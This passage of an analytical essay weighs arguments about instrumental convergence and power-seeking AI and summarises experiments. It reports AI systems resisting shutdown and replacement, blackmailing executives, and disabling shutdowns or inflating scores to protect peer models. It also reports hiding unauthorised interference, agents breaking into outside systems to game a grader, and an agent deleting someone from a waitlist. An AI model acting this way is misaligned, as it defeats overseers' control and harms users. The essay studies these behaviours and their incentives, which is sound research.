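### Dreamland

The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad proposes replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the robot does harmless things such as counting sheep. It can move freely between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland has 12 states and the robot could otherwise settle in one of three rooms, a robot with random rewards would go to Dreamland with a probability of 12/15, or 80 per cent. By the reasoning that predicts robots will avoid shutdown, most would now choose to enter Dreamland.

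A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then there would be an easy way to make robots safe. The defender could instead answer that a sensible robot would value all 12 states about equally and treat them as one. This answer is more plausible, but it means no longer counting states. By the same reasoning, if the kitchen, office and garden always had the same reward, staying on would be optimal only 50 per cent of the time.

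This objection doesn't apply to Russell's coffee robot, because the robot couldn't deliver coffee while off even if we divided "off" into 12 kinds of sheep-counting. The informal argument relies on facts about which means serve which goals. The theorems rely on symmetry instead, which makes them exact but sensitive to how someone draws the diagram.

### Random desires and chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow, also a philosopher, asks what follows if an agent's desires really are random. He imagines an agent, Sia, and randomly draws the value she assigns to each possible world, independently of the others, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value. If she has only two acts, and each leads to fixed probabilities over worlds, she is equally likely to prefer either. Random desires alone give her no general preference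 for acts that people would describe as gaining resources.

Gallow finds three biases. Sia tends to preserve her present desires, as Bostrom predicted. She also tends to favour acts that leave less to chance and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe.

The bias against chance appears once there are more than two acts. Suppose that one act leads to a known world, two others are each an even gamble between two worlds, and all five worlds are different. With normally distributed values, Sia picks the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each gamble about 32 per cent. She picks each gamble less often because the winning act usually has an extremely high value, and averaging two random values makes such an extreme less likely.

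At the junction, this bias can work against the bias towards having more choices. If life in each room is predictable, staying on is optimal 75 per cent of the time, as before. If each room has two equally likely outcomes and being off is still predictable, the figure falls to about 70 per cent. With a hundred equally likely outcomes, it falls to about 53 per cent, because all three rooms have expected values close to the average, so being off is almost as likely to be better than all three as not.

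But being off might be the less predictable option, because the world would keep changing and the robot could no longer influence it. The bias against chance would then also favour staying on. When someone asked about a case where the two biases conflict, Gallow replied that he had "no idea" which would be stronger.

### When one option clearly gives more power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about randomness. Any rearrangement of the agent's values must be as likely as the original, no assignment of values can be ruled out in advance, and the agent must not be indifferent to everything. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and maximises expected utility. Tarsney defines its power by the range of lotteries (sets of probabilities over final outcomes) it can bring about.

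If one option allows every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the additional lotteries let the agent do a little better whatever it wants, the agent is certain to choose that option and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing, which has much the same effect as being off, and can also do other things. This argument supports the informal case for self-preservation better than counting end states does, because it doesn't depend on how many states there are.

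Most real options open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half and leaves the other three at a sixth each.

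An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets 1 from the first option, by ruling out the bad outcome, and 0.83 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 0.33 from the first option and 0.5 from the second. Neither option gives more power in general, so predicting which one an agent will choose requires some knowledge of its values.

Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents would seek power by default, but concludes that it may be of little use for prediction. The main exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would benefit from such power, so most would be tempted to seek it unless doing so had very serious downsides or they expected to do well anyway. Where even the strongest agents have serious rivals, seeking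 power is riskier and rules out other attractive options, such as a quiet life.

The dispute between Russell and Zador therefore depends partly on how powerful AI systems will become relative to everyone else. Tarsney says the most useful figure would be the probability that an agent seeks power when its chances of success are limited and failure would have serious consequences. He leaves this calculation to future work because it requires realistic assumptions about the agent's goals and the consequences it would face.

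### Power over people

An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could get any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the order. Power leads to conflict when agents want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would take power from others.

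Thorstad stresses the large gap between the theorems, which mainly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and the fear that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. An agent might value its options without going to such lengths to keep them, just as most people value money but don't rob banks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, again judges the theorems too weak to support that fear.

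## Whether useful means would be pursued

Thorstad's doubts about the theorems belong to a wider complaint. Bostrom's definition moves from the claim that certain means would help many agents to the claim that many agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad thinks that this move needs its own defence, and that fears of catastrophe need a further one. He separates three claims:

1. Goal Realization: some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
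2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim is the easiest to support. But Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that even this claim requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts undermine the frightening conclusion. On one account, an act promotes a goal by making it more probable, but this doesn't specify what to compare the act with. The coffee calculation avoids this difficulty because it compares the scores of two actions open to the robot.

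The second claim is about agents, so it needs a premise about how they choose. Tarsney describes the usual premise as minimal instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are instrumentally rational to the extent that they adopt suitable means to their ends. But a useful means can be unsuitable if it uses too many resources or damages something else the agent wants.

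The third claim also needs a premise about degree. Thorstad hopes his employer will keep paying him each month, so he does pursue money. But hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most people would find it unappealing even if they could get it.

### Small and catastrophic misalignment

The usual informal defence of the third claim starts from misalignment, meaning that a system has goals people would not want it to have. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, expects aligned systems to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but no threat to humanity. A dangerous machine would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering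 people, or value something else so highly that getting it outweighed that harm.

Researchers have found many milder failures. In one case, they wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but came to value the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

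Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow into catastrophic ones, because they came from very simple systems. Russell imagines a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and it refused on moral grounds. He argues that a system with such a broad understanding of human life is much less likely to take an instruction so crudely.

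GPT-4o's answer is fairly weak evidence, since a system can answer a question correctly and still act differently when it has a task to finish. But Thorstad is right that the brick and key examples do not establish the third claim. Defenders of that claim need a reason to expect misalignment to remain severe in systems that understand what people want.

### A robot that also wants to obey

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many final goals, and that self-preservation may serve one of them without serving the whole set. Staying switched on helps a robot deliver coffee, but it may conflict with the robot's desire to respect people's wishes.

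Suppose the coffee robot still values a delivery at 1 but also values obedience, so disabling its switch reduces its utility by d. There is a 0.1 chance of shutdown, and disabling the switch takes no effort.

Leave the switch alone: 0.9

Disable the switch: 1 − d

The robot leaves the switch alone if d is above 0.1, that is, if its desire to obey is worth more than a tenth of a cup of coffee. It does so even though disabling the switch would make the coffee more likely to arrive.

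The desire to obey, d, has to be stronger if someone has already ordered the robot to stop. Obeying then scores 0 and carrying on scores 1 − d, so the robot obeys only if d is above 1. If the job is to deliver 1,000 cups, d has to be above 1,000. A robot with a fixed desire to obey will therefore disobey if the job involves enough coffee. A robot that ranked obedience above any amount of coffee would obey however large the job was.

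The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under several assumptions about an agent's preferences, the agent will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button whenever it expects a better outcome from staying on. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad objects that an agent that respects human preferences would care about having interfered, at least once someone had asked it to shut down.

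Thorstad compares this with walking his dog. The dog picks up something disgusting and would prefer to eat it, but prefers to drop it when Thorstad tells him to. A robot with preferences like these scores 1 for delivering the coffee if nobody tells it to stop, 0 for stopping when told, and 1 − d for carrying on after being told to stop. If d is 2, carrying on scores −1, so the robot obeys every order to stop that it hears.

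This robot would still prefer that no order came. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that someone will call it back, and switching off its microphone lowers its payoff by c. Its expected payoff is 0.9 if it listens and 1 − c if it doesn't, so it switches off the microphone when c is below 0.1. The original coffee robot disabled its switch under the same condition. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem covers this case, since it requires agents to comply with requests and not to try to prevent them. To leave the microphone on in such cases, a robot would have to care about what people want, not just about whether it has disobeyed them.

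A request to stop also gives the robot information, as in the off-switch game. Suppose the request raises the robot's estimate of the chance that carrying on will scald a child from almost nothing to 2 per cent. If the robot scores scalding a child at −100, carrying on without harm at 1 and stopping at 0, then carrying on is worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the robot stops even if it places no value on obedience. This only works if the robot gives scalding a child a negative score.

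Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many final goals. He accepts that it may be hard to build agents that always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that agents would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning against it.

Omohundro could accept much of this, because he always allowed that something could counteract the drives he described. The remaining disagreement is whether training would reliably produce a desire to obey that is strong enough to do this and that covers acts like switching off the microphone.

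### Competing values

The robot in these calculations still adds everything up into one score. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligent organisms do not work this way. Natural selection gave them many separate mechanisms for rejecting bad actions before those actions could kill them. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Different situations trigger different mechanisms, which often conflict. A person who wants to lose weight eats without restraint when hungry, then remembers the goal when less hungry.

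Heylighen thinks that these conflicts keep behaviour from becoming extreme, because a plan that satisfies one value will usually violate others. He thinks language models have absorbed a similar mixture of values from human writing. If someone asked one to design a highly productive paperclip factory, it would not propose human flesh as a raw material, even if it knew how to make paperclips from it.

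He also argues that a machine with a single overriding goal could not work out how to remove everything in its way, because no computer could complete the analysis. Its list of obstacles would have to include hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. The machine would also have to consider how its solutions affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal would deal with the termites but introduce rust.

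This second argument is unconvincing because an agent can remove one obstacle without listing them all. The coffee robot only has to notice its off switch. People likewise lock their doors even though they can't foresee every misfortune.

Heylighen's first argument is better, but it is mainly an argument against catastrophic pursuit of useful means. Animals with many competing drives still avoid being killed, and staying alive serves nearly all of them. People have mixed and inconsistent values, yet most people want money. Having several goals can therefore make a common means more useful, while also limiting what an agent will do to get it. Heylighen also points out that language models have no intrinsic motive for self-preservation, but the coffee robot had none either, and some models have evaded shutdown in experiments.

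### The timing problem

Goal preservation faces a separate objection. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational.

A critic of the paper simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that if she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer has the goal, and she leaves the wall half painted. On this view, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

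The objection that Marian was wrong to give up a perfectly good goal concerns what Southan and colleagues call ends-rationality, which is about having reasons for one's ends. Means-rationality is about adopting suitable means to those ends. Defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on ends-rationality, because they want their conclusion to hold for agents with almost any final goal.

An obvious objection is that Marian acts irrationally on the first day, because she still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she presses the button. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that throwing away her brushes would normally be irrational, because she would later lack the means to a goal she still had. They think giving up the goal itself is different, because when the wall is left unpainted, she no longer has the goal of painting it.

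The critic, commenting on *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan's post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, answers that irrationality consists in failing to take a necessary means to a goal, not in failing to achieve the goal. According to the critic, Marian fails to take a necessary means when she decides not to press the button.

Other commenters said the answer depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the future. Suppose a machine wants paperclips and makes 10 a day. It can make paperclips on both of the next two days, or it can make 10 on the first day and then change its goal so that on the second day it wants cakes and bakes 10.

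| How the machine scores the two days | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By today's goal on both days | 20 | 10 |
| By today's goal, counting today only | 10 | 10 |
| By whichever goal it has each day | 20 | 20 |

A machine that uses the first rule keeps its goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the standard argument that an agent that cares only about maximising some number will never choose an action it can foresee would make it maximise a different number instead. The second rule makes the machine indifferent to whether its goal changes, but also too short-sighted to plan for tomorrow. Under the third rule, the machine would be indifferent between paperclips and cakes, but it would do better by switching to a goal that was trivial to achieve.

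Southan replied that the paper doesn't assume any of these rules or predict what an AI will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. He claims only that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

That is a fair objection to deriving goal preservation from rationality alone. It has little force against the four-step argument, where the agent chooses by its current ranking of predicted outcomes. If that ranking covers what happens tomorrow, the agent uses the first rule. The bias towards preserving present desires that Gallow found also supports this conclusion.

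### When seeking power pays

Even an agent with no scruples would have to consider whether seeking power was worth the risk. Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true for an AI to rationally try to take over the world, and says the same reasoning applies to lesser acts, such as interfering with shutdown.

An AI would seek power as a means to its goals only if it can plan and its plans control what it does. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan and still produce its answers without following one. The AI also has to consider plans for taking power, and stick to one long enough to carry it out. Finally, it has to care about some outcome over a long enough period. If it only cares about delivering coffee within five minutes, a takeover that takes longer can't help.

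If all this holds, the decision depends on the AI's incentives. Let q be the chance that the attempt succeeds. Let S be the value the AI places on success, minus whatever it dislikes about the means, and let F be the value it places on a failed attempt. B is the value of its best cooperative option. On a simple expected-value calculation, the attempt pays when

qS + (1 − q)F > B

If S is greater than B and B is greater than F, this means that q must be above (B − F)/(S − F).

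| Situation | S | F | B | Attempt pays when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee robot can cooperate and will probably deliver | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Failure would also bring a severe penalty | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 95% |
| People will almost certainly scrap the robot | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| The robot wants 100 times what people will allow | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| The robot strongly dislikes deceiving people | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | Never |

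The threshold also falls if the consequences of failure are mild. If a coffee robot caught tampering with its switch gets only a reprimand, so that F is 0.88, the threshold is about 17 per cent instead of 90. An AI might therefore have good reason to try small acts of resistance long before it had any reason to attempt a takeover.

Carlsmith thinks the classic case for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, the consequences of failure hardly matter, and even a slight preference for the world after a takeover could be enough to motivate one. If there are many ways to take over, an AI averse to killing or lying could look for one that avoided both.

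The question is more complicated if success is uncertain or there are only a few routes to it. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world might make them slightly more certain that the paperclip exists, but they would have to leave their family for a month, so they would do better to stay at home. People can also make cooperation more attractive to an AI, for example by letting it earn money lawfully and spend it on what it values.

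In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than people. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, during which cooperation would have to remain the better option as AI systems grew stronger. Carlsmith describes ways to reduce the incentive to seek power, but most work best while AI systems can still fail.

### Training for long tasks

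The strongest defence of the second claim relies on what developers train AI systems to do. Developers want systems that can finish a week-long programming project or run a company, so they have reason to reward systems for completing long tasks.

Suppose each step of a task has a 2 per cent chance of producing an obstacle, such as an expired password or a crashed server. A system that gives up at the first obstacle will finish 90 per cent of five-step tasks but only 36 per cent of fifty-step tasks. A system that always finds a way round will finish nearly all of both. Training that rewards finished tasks will favour the persistent system, and its advantage will be much greater on longer tasks. Training will favour persistence even if the system has no single goal and isn't rational in every respect.

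Thorstad describes a simple case from work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a grid. The game ends after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds three more. Pressing the button earns no reward in itself, but agents trained with standard reinforcement learning often press it because they need the extra time to collect both coins.

Cullen and colleagues instead trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer games. These agents choose at random between pressing the button and taking the nearer coin, so they collect fewer coins on average. Thorstad worries about this loss of performance, which could be made arbitrarily large by adding coins to collect in the extra time. His worry also supports the defence, because a developer who trained only for performance would have reason to prefer agents that prolong the game.

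Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains the general pattern using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, meaning what is necessary to achieve a given end. When developers give a system an end that it must pursue over a long period, some conditions become necessary for achieving it. Fourie concludes that people should expect to manage instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the pattern doesn't depend on any bias among randomly chosen goals, because a goal that takes time to achieve already requires the system to keep running.

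This is a good argument that systems would often pursue useful means, but it supports the claim about catastrophe much less. Training favours the means that earned reward, and developers can penalise a system for evading a person's instructions. A supervisor's order to stop and an expired password can both prevent the system from finishing its task, so the success of these penalties depends on whether it learns to treat the two differently.

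## What experiments on language models show

Most language models stop when someone clearly tells them to, but researchers have found situations in which some resist. This behaviour could have at least three sources. A model may reason, as the coffee robot does, that it can't finish its task once it is off. It may imitate human text, in which people often fear death and stand by their friends. Or it may respond to a shutdown order with a habit that training rewarded, such as getting round whatever blocks a task, without any such reasoning.

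Resistance would look different depending on its source. If it comes from reasoning about means, it should stop when it no longer helps with any goal the model has. If it comes from imitation, it could continue without such a goal, and it should depend heavily on the role and story in the prompt. If it is a habit learned in training, it should grow during the stage that rewards it. The sources can also combine, since a model could pick up a goal from human text and then reason about how to achieve it.

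Engineers who separate learning from valuing would have to treat each source of resistance to shutdown differently. Changing what a judge scores highly could remove a reason to resist shutdown but might not affect a habit stored in the weights that choose actions. A network that learns by continuing human text may also pick up human drives before anyone attaches a judge to it.

### Incidents and tests in 2026

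The clearest recent case of AI agents seeking resources came from a test of their cybersecurity skills. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the agents had reached the public internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, summarise the later investigations. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers. The automated grader checked only whether answers were correct, but the agents expected it to reject answers obtained that way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

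Most of this fits the four-step argument. Nobody gave the agents the goal of entering other computers, and they did it because they thought it would help them pass their tests. The argument fits less well with the agents that risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group, or with the one that justified continuing partly with the words "Peers doing it."

Lu and Bengio also describe a case from ordinary use. A man asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the first person on the list without being told to, and could not put them back.

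In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from six companies in a simulated AI laboratory. The agent's job was to help run an experiment that might remove a model's ability to report on its own states. Messages in the agent's workspace showed that it had already objected and that the project lead had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised act in one run. The other ten models never hid one, but all of them sometimes interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in as many as 13 runs.

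In only 20 runs, a model that hid its interference 10 per cent of the time would still have a 12 per cent chance of never doing so. The researchers also adjusted the scenario to bring out misbehaviour in particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

In the most fully described run, Gemini reasoned that open resistance would fail. This was reasoning about means, but it served the objection rather than the assigned task. Since the objection came from messages in the workspace, Gemini may have been playing a character it had read about. In 12 of the 20 runs, it also remarked that the situation might be a test, but it hid its interference about as often in those runs as in the others.

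Tests closer to normal work have found less scheming. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's research code, with opportunities to pursue instrumental goals. In a real internal setting, the models did not scheme without encouragement. They sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to be goal-directed or aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal. The first two steps of the argument require a model to rank outcomes and foresee effects on itself, and these prompts would strengthen both tendencies.

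### Shutdown during a maths task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, ran the best-known shutdown experiments. They asked a model to solve a series of maths problems, then told it partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. In the first trials, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026). It did so in 7 of 100 runs when the researchers instructed it to allow the shutdown.

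A 2026 version covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

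Thorstad thinks these results provide little support for fears of catastrophe. Nothing in the maths task could do serious harm, the study used only one task, and a single model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the models were told to comply.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* to find out why models resisted shutdown. They suspected that the instructions were unclear, because a model that accepted the shutdown would fail to produce the maths answers it had also been asked for. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several conditions.

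| What the model learned | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown would interrupt the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with clear priority for the shutdown over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown would come only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. It counted a model that stopped to save its work as failing to comply, so Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93 per cent of runs. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

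The last condition matches LeCun's point about the coffee robot once it has delivered the coffee, and all three models let the shutdown happen. A model that feared death the way people do would still have had a reason to resist, especially when it expected a newer model to replace it. These results therefore fit reasoning about means, restrained by obedience, better than they fit imitation of human fear. However, Chin also reports Palisade's finding that models resisted more when they learned that nobody would ever run them again, which fits imitation better.

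Gemini's written reasoning also supports this interpretation. When Gemini failed to comply after the advance notice, its reasoning included statements that it needed to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. But the reasoning often showed confusion. In 89 per cent of the failures after advance notice, it contained speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, compared with 33 per cent of the failures without notice.

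In the discussion below the post, a commenter argued that unclear instructions were the wrong explanation. According to the commenter, the models had noticed that being shut down would stop them from finishing, as instrumental convergence predicts, and had merely given explicit instructions more weight. One of the investigators accepted that this was a "narrow" form of instrumental convergence, in which the goal comes from the prompt, but thought the experiment provided no evidence for the general tendency toward self-preservation that training might produce.

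The commenter replied that the danger would be much the same if a model worked out the value of survival again in every session. The investigator disagreed, because whoever writes the goal into the prompt can also add a constraint that overrides it. Adding a constraint worked here, but Grok 4 needed a very emphatic one, and nobody can list in advance every useful means that a model should avoid.

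Both attribute the resistance to the task. But a rewarded habit could produce the same results, and Chin says that researchers at Palisade suggested this too. Training on maths and coding rewards correct final answers, so it may teach models to get round obstacles even when this means ignoring some of their instructions. Such a habit would also stop once the task was finished. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could promise the model that the task would resume automatically after the shutdown. A model reasoning about means would then have very little reason to resist, but one acting from habit might still do so.

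### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models in simulated companies. Each model had a harmless business goal, access to sensitive information and permission to send email. In some versions, the company planned to replace the model with an updated one, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer took harmful actions, such as blackmailing officials or leaking secrets, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They often did so despite direct orders not to. Anthropic had deliberately removed the harmless alternatives, so the study shows that models can act this way under pressure but doesn't measure how often they would in real workplaces.

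In one control condition, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same priorities and better performance, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. Most models still blackmailed the executive. If a model believed this description, staying in operation would not further any goal it shared with the company, so the coffee robot's instrumental reasoning would give it no reason to resist.

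Some models distrusted the description, so for them the calculation could still favour resistance. Others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical", which resemble lines for a threatened character in a story. Anthropic suspected that the cause was a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

Later work by Google DeepMind supports the explanation that models reason about means to their goals. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that DeepMind found earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without this language, the rate fell almost to zero. Tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 showed a similar effect on a smaller scale. According to Chin, o1 tried to disable monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests when given a strongly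 worded goal, and in less than 1 per cent otherwise.

In later work that Chin summarises, Anthropic trained Claude on examples of AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI, which reduced the rate of the original blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. More recent Claude models score at or near zero. The principles may account for some of the drop, but if the stories also helped, it is plausible that fiction about badly behaved AI contributed to the blackmail.

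### Protecting other models

In the spring of 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues at two Californian universities tested whether models would protect one another. They asked each of seven models to assess another model or manage the files that stored it. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown, and the researchers did not instruct the models to prevent this.

Kahn reports that all seven models protected another model at significant rates, by inflating its scores, disabling its shutdown or copying it elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two models had worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

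This behaviour is hard to explain as a means to the assigned goal, because it ruins the assigned job. Lu and Bengio suggest that models may be imitating human drives learned from text, with the protection of peers as their main example. This suggestion is supported by the finding that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it knew of a peer, and in 1 per cent when it did not. A peer's presence shouldn't make survival so much more useful for an assessment task. Gemini 3 Flash gave a more human reason, that its peer would "lose its partner".

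*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, confirmed that models protect trusted peers more, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as the AI, so their behavior was not specific to AI peers.

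The result is consistent with imitation, since human writing contains many examples of people covering for a colleague. It could also come from safety training, if models learned to avoid harming people and applied this too broadly. Ignorance of the instructions is a poor explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5, because 99 per cent of its transcripts with misbehaviour include both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a reason for going ahead.

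### Arguing for one's own side

A model might also favour itself because of its assigned role. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave models the test scores of a deployed AI system and a slightly better candidate, then asked whether to replace the deployed system. In each scenario, a model answered once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. Its self-preservation rate was the share of 1,000 scenarios in which it chose to keep the deployed system when playing that system, but to replace it when playing the candidate.

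Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5 per cent, and a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first had the highest, at 77.7 per cent. Reversals were most common when the candidate was less than two percentage points better. A model would cite the costs of switching when it was the deployed system but dismiss them when it was the candidate.

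A model could show the same pattern by arguing for whichever role it was assigned, as a lawyer argues for a client, without caring which system was chosen. To test this, Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral judge. Models playing the candidate usually agreed with the judge, while the most biased models often disagreed with it when playing the deployed system. So the bias comes mainly from the role of the deployed system, which faces replacement. But a model could also produce this result by playing the part of an employee whose job is threatened.

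More reasoning reduced the models' bias against being replaced. The rate of bias fell from 70 per cent with little reasoning to 38 per cent with a lot in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and from 86 per cent without reasoning to 42 per cent with it in Qwen3-8B. If the models had resisted being replaced because they worked out that survival was useful, longer reasoning should not have made them so much more willing to accept replacement, so imitation or habit seems a more likely cause.

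Reasoning models may detect that they are being tested, which complicates the results. When the researchers told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being tested, its rate fell from 33 to 20 per cent. A low rate also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In a version of the test with real models and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced, even by models with worse scores.

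### Turning the tendency up or down

Prompts can change these tendencies greatly. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested this with InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, gaining access and deceiving people. Each prompt included one of two short added passages, which either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the job or told it to be open and accept being overridden. Another model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the unwanted behaviour.

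| Version of Qwen3-30B | With the first passage | With the second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training to follow instructions | 60% | 25% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
| Trained for longer reasoning | 73% | 4% |

The high figures partly measure instruction-following, since the first passage came close to asking for the behaviour. The low figures are more informative because they show that a sentence or two in the prompt could almost eliminate the behaviour, though anyone who can write the prompt can also bring it back.

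*Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* reports that phrases encouraging Gemini 3.1 Pro to think long-term and act independently had opposite effects depending on the rest of the prompt. A model that simply calculated the best means to its goal should behave more consistently.

Training on text can also directly produce arguments for self-preservation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on single answers that treated the models' continued operation as worth preserving. When asked whether it was alive, the model in one answer said it was not biologically alive, then explained what work and knowledge would be lost if it were shut down.

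The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios, in conversations of up to eight turns. Training on rewritten answers had the strongest effect. In one conversation, which a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for its own survival but did not refuse instructions or deceive anyone. Imitation is therefore enough to make a model argue for its survival, but more evidence is needed to show that imitation alone would make a model sabotage a shutdown.

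### Changes during training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained mainly by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more than models tuned on human feedback. Comparing finished models can't settle this by itself, because they also differ in size, data and developer. It would be better to test one model at different stages of its training.

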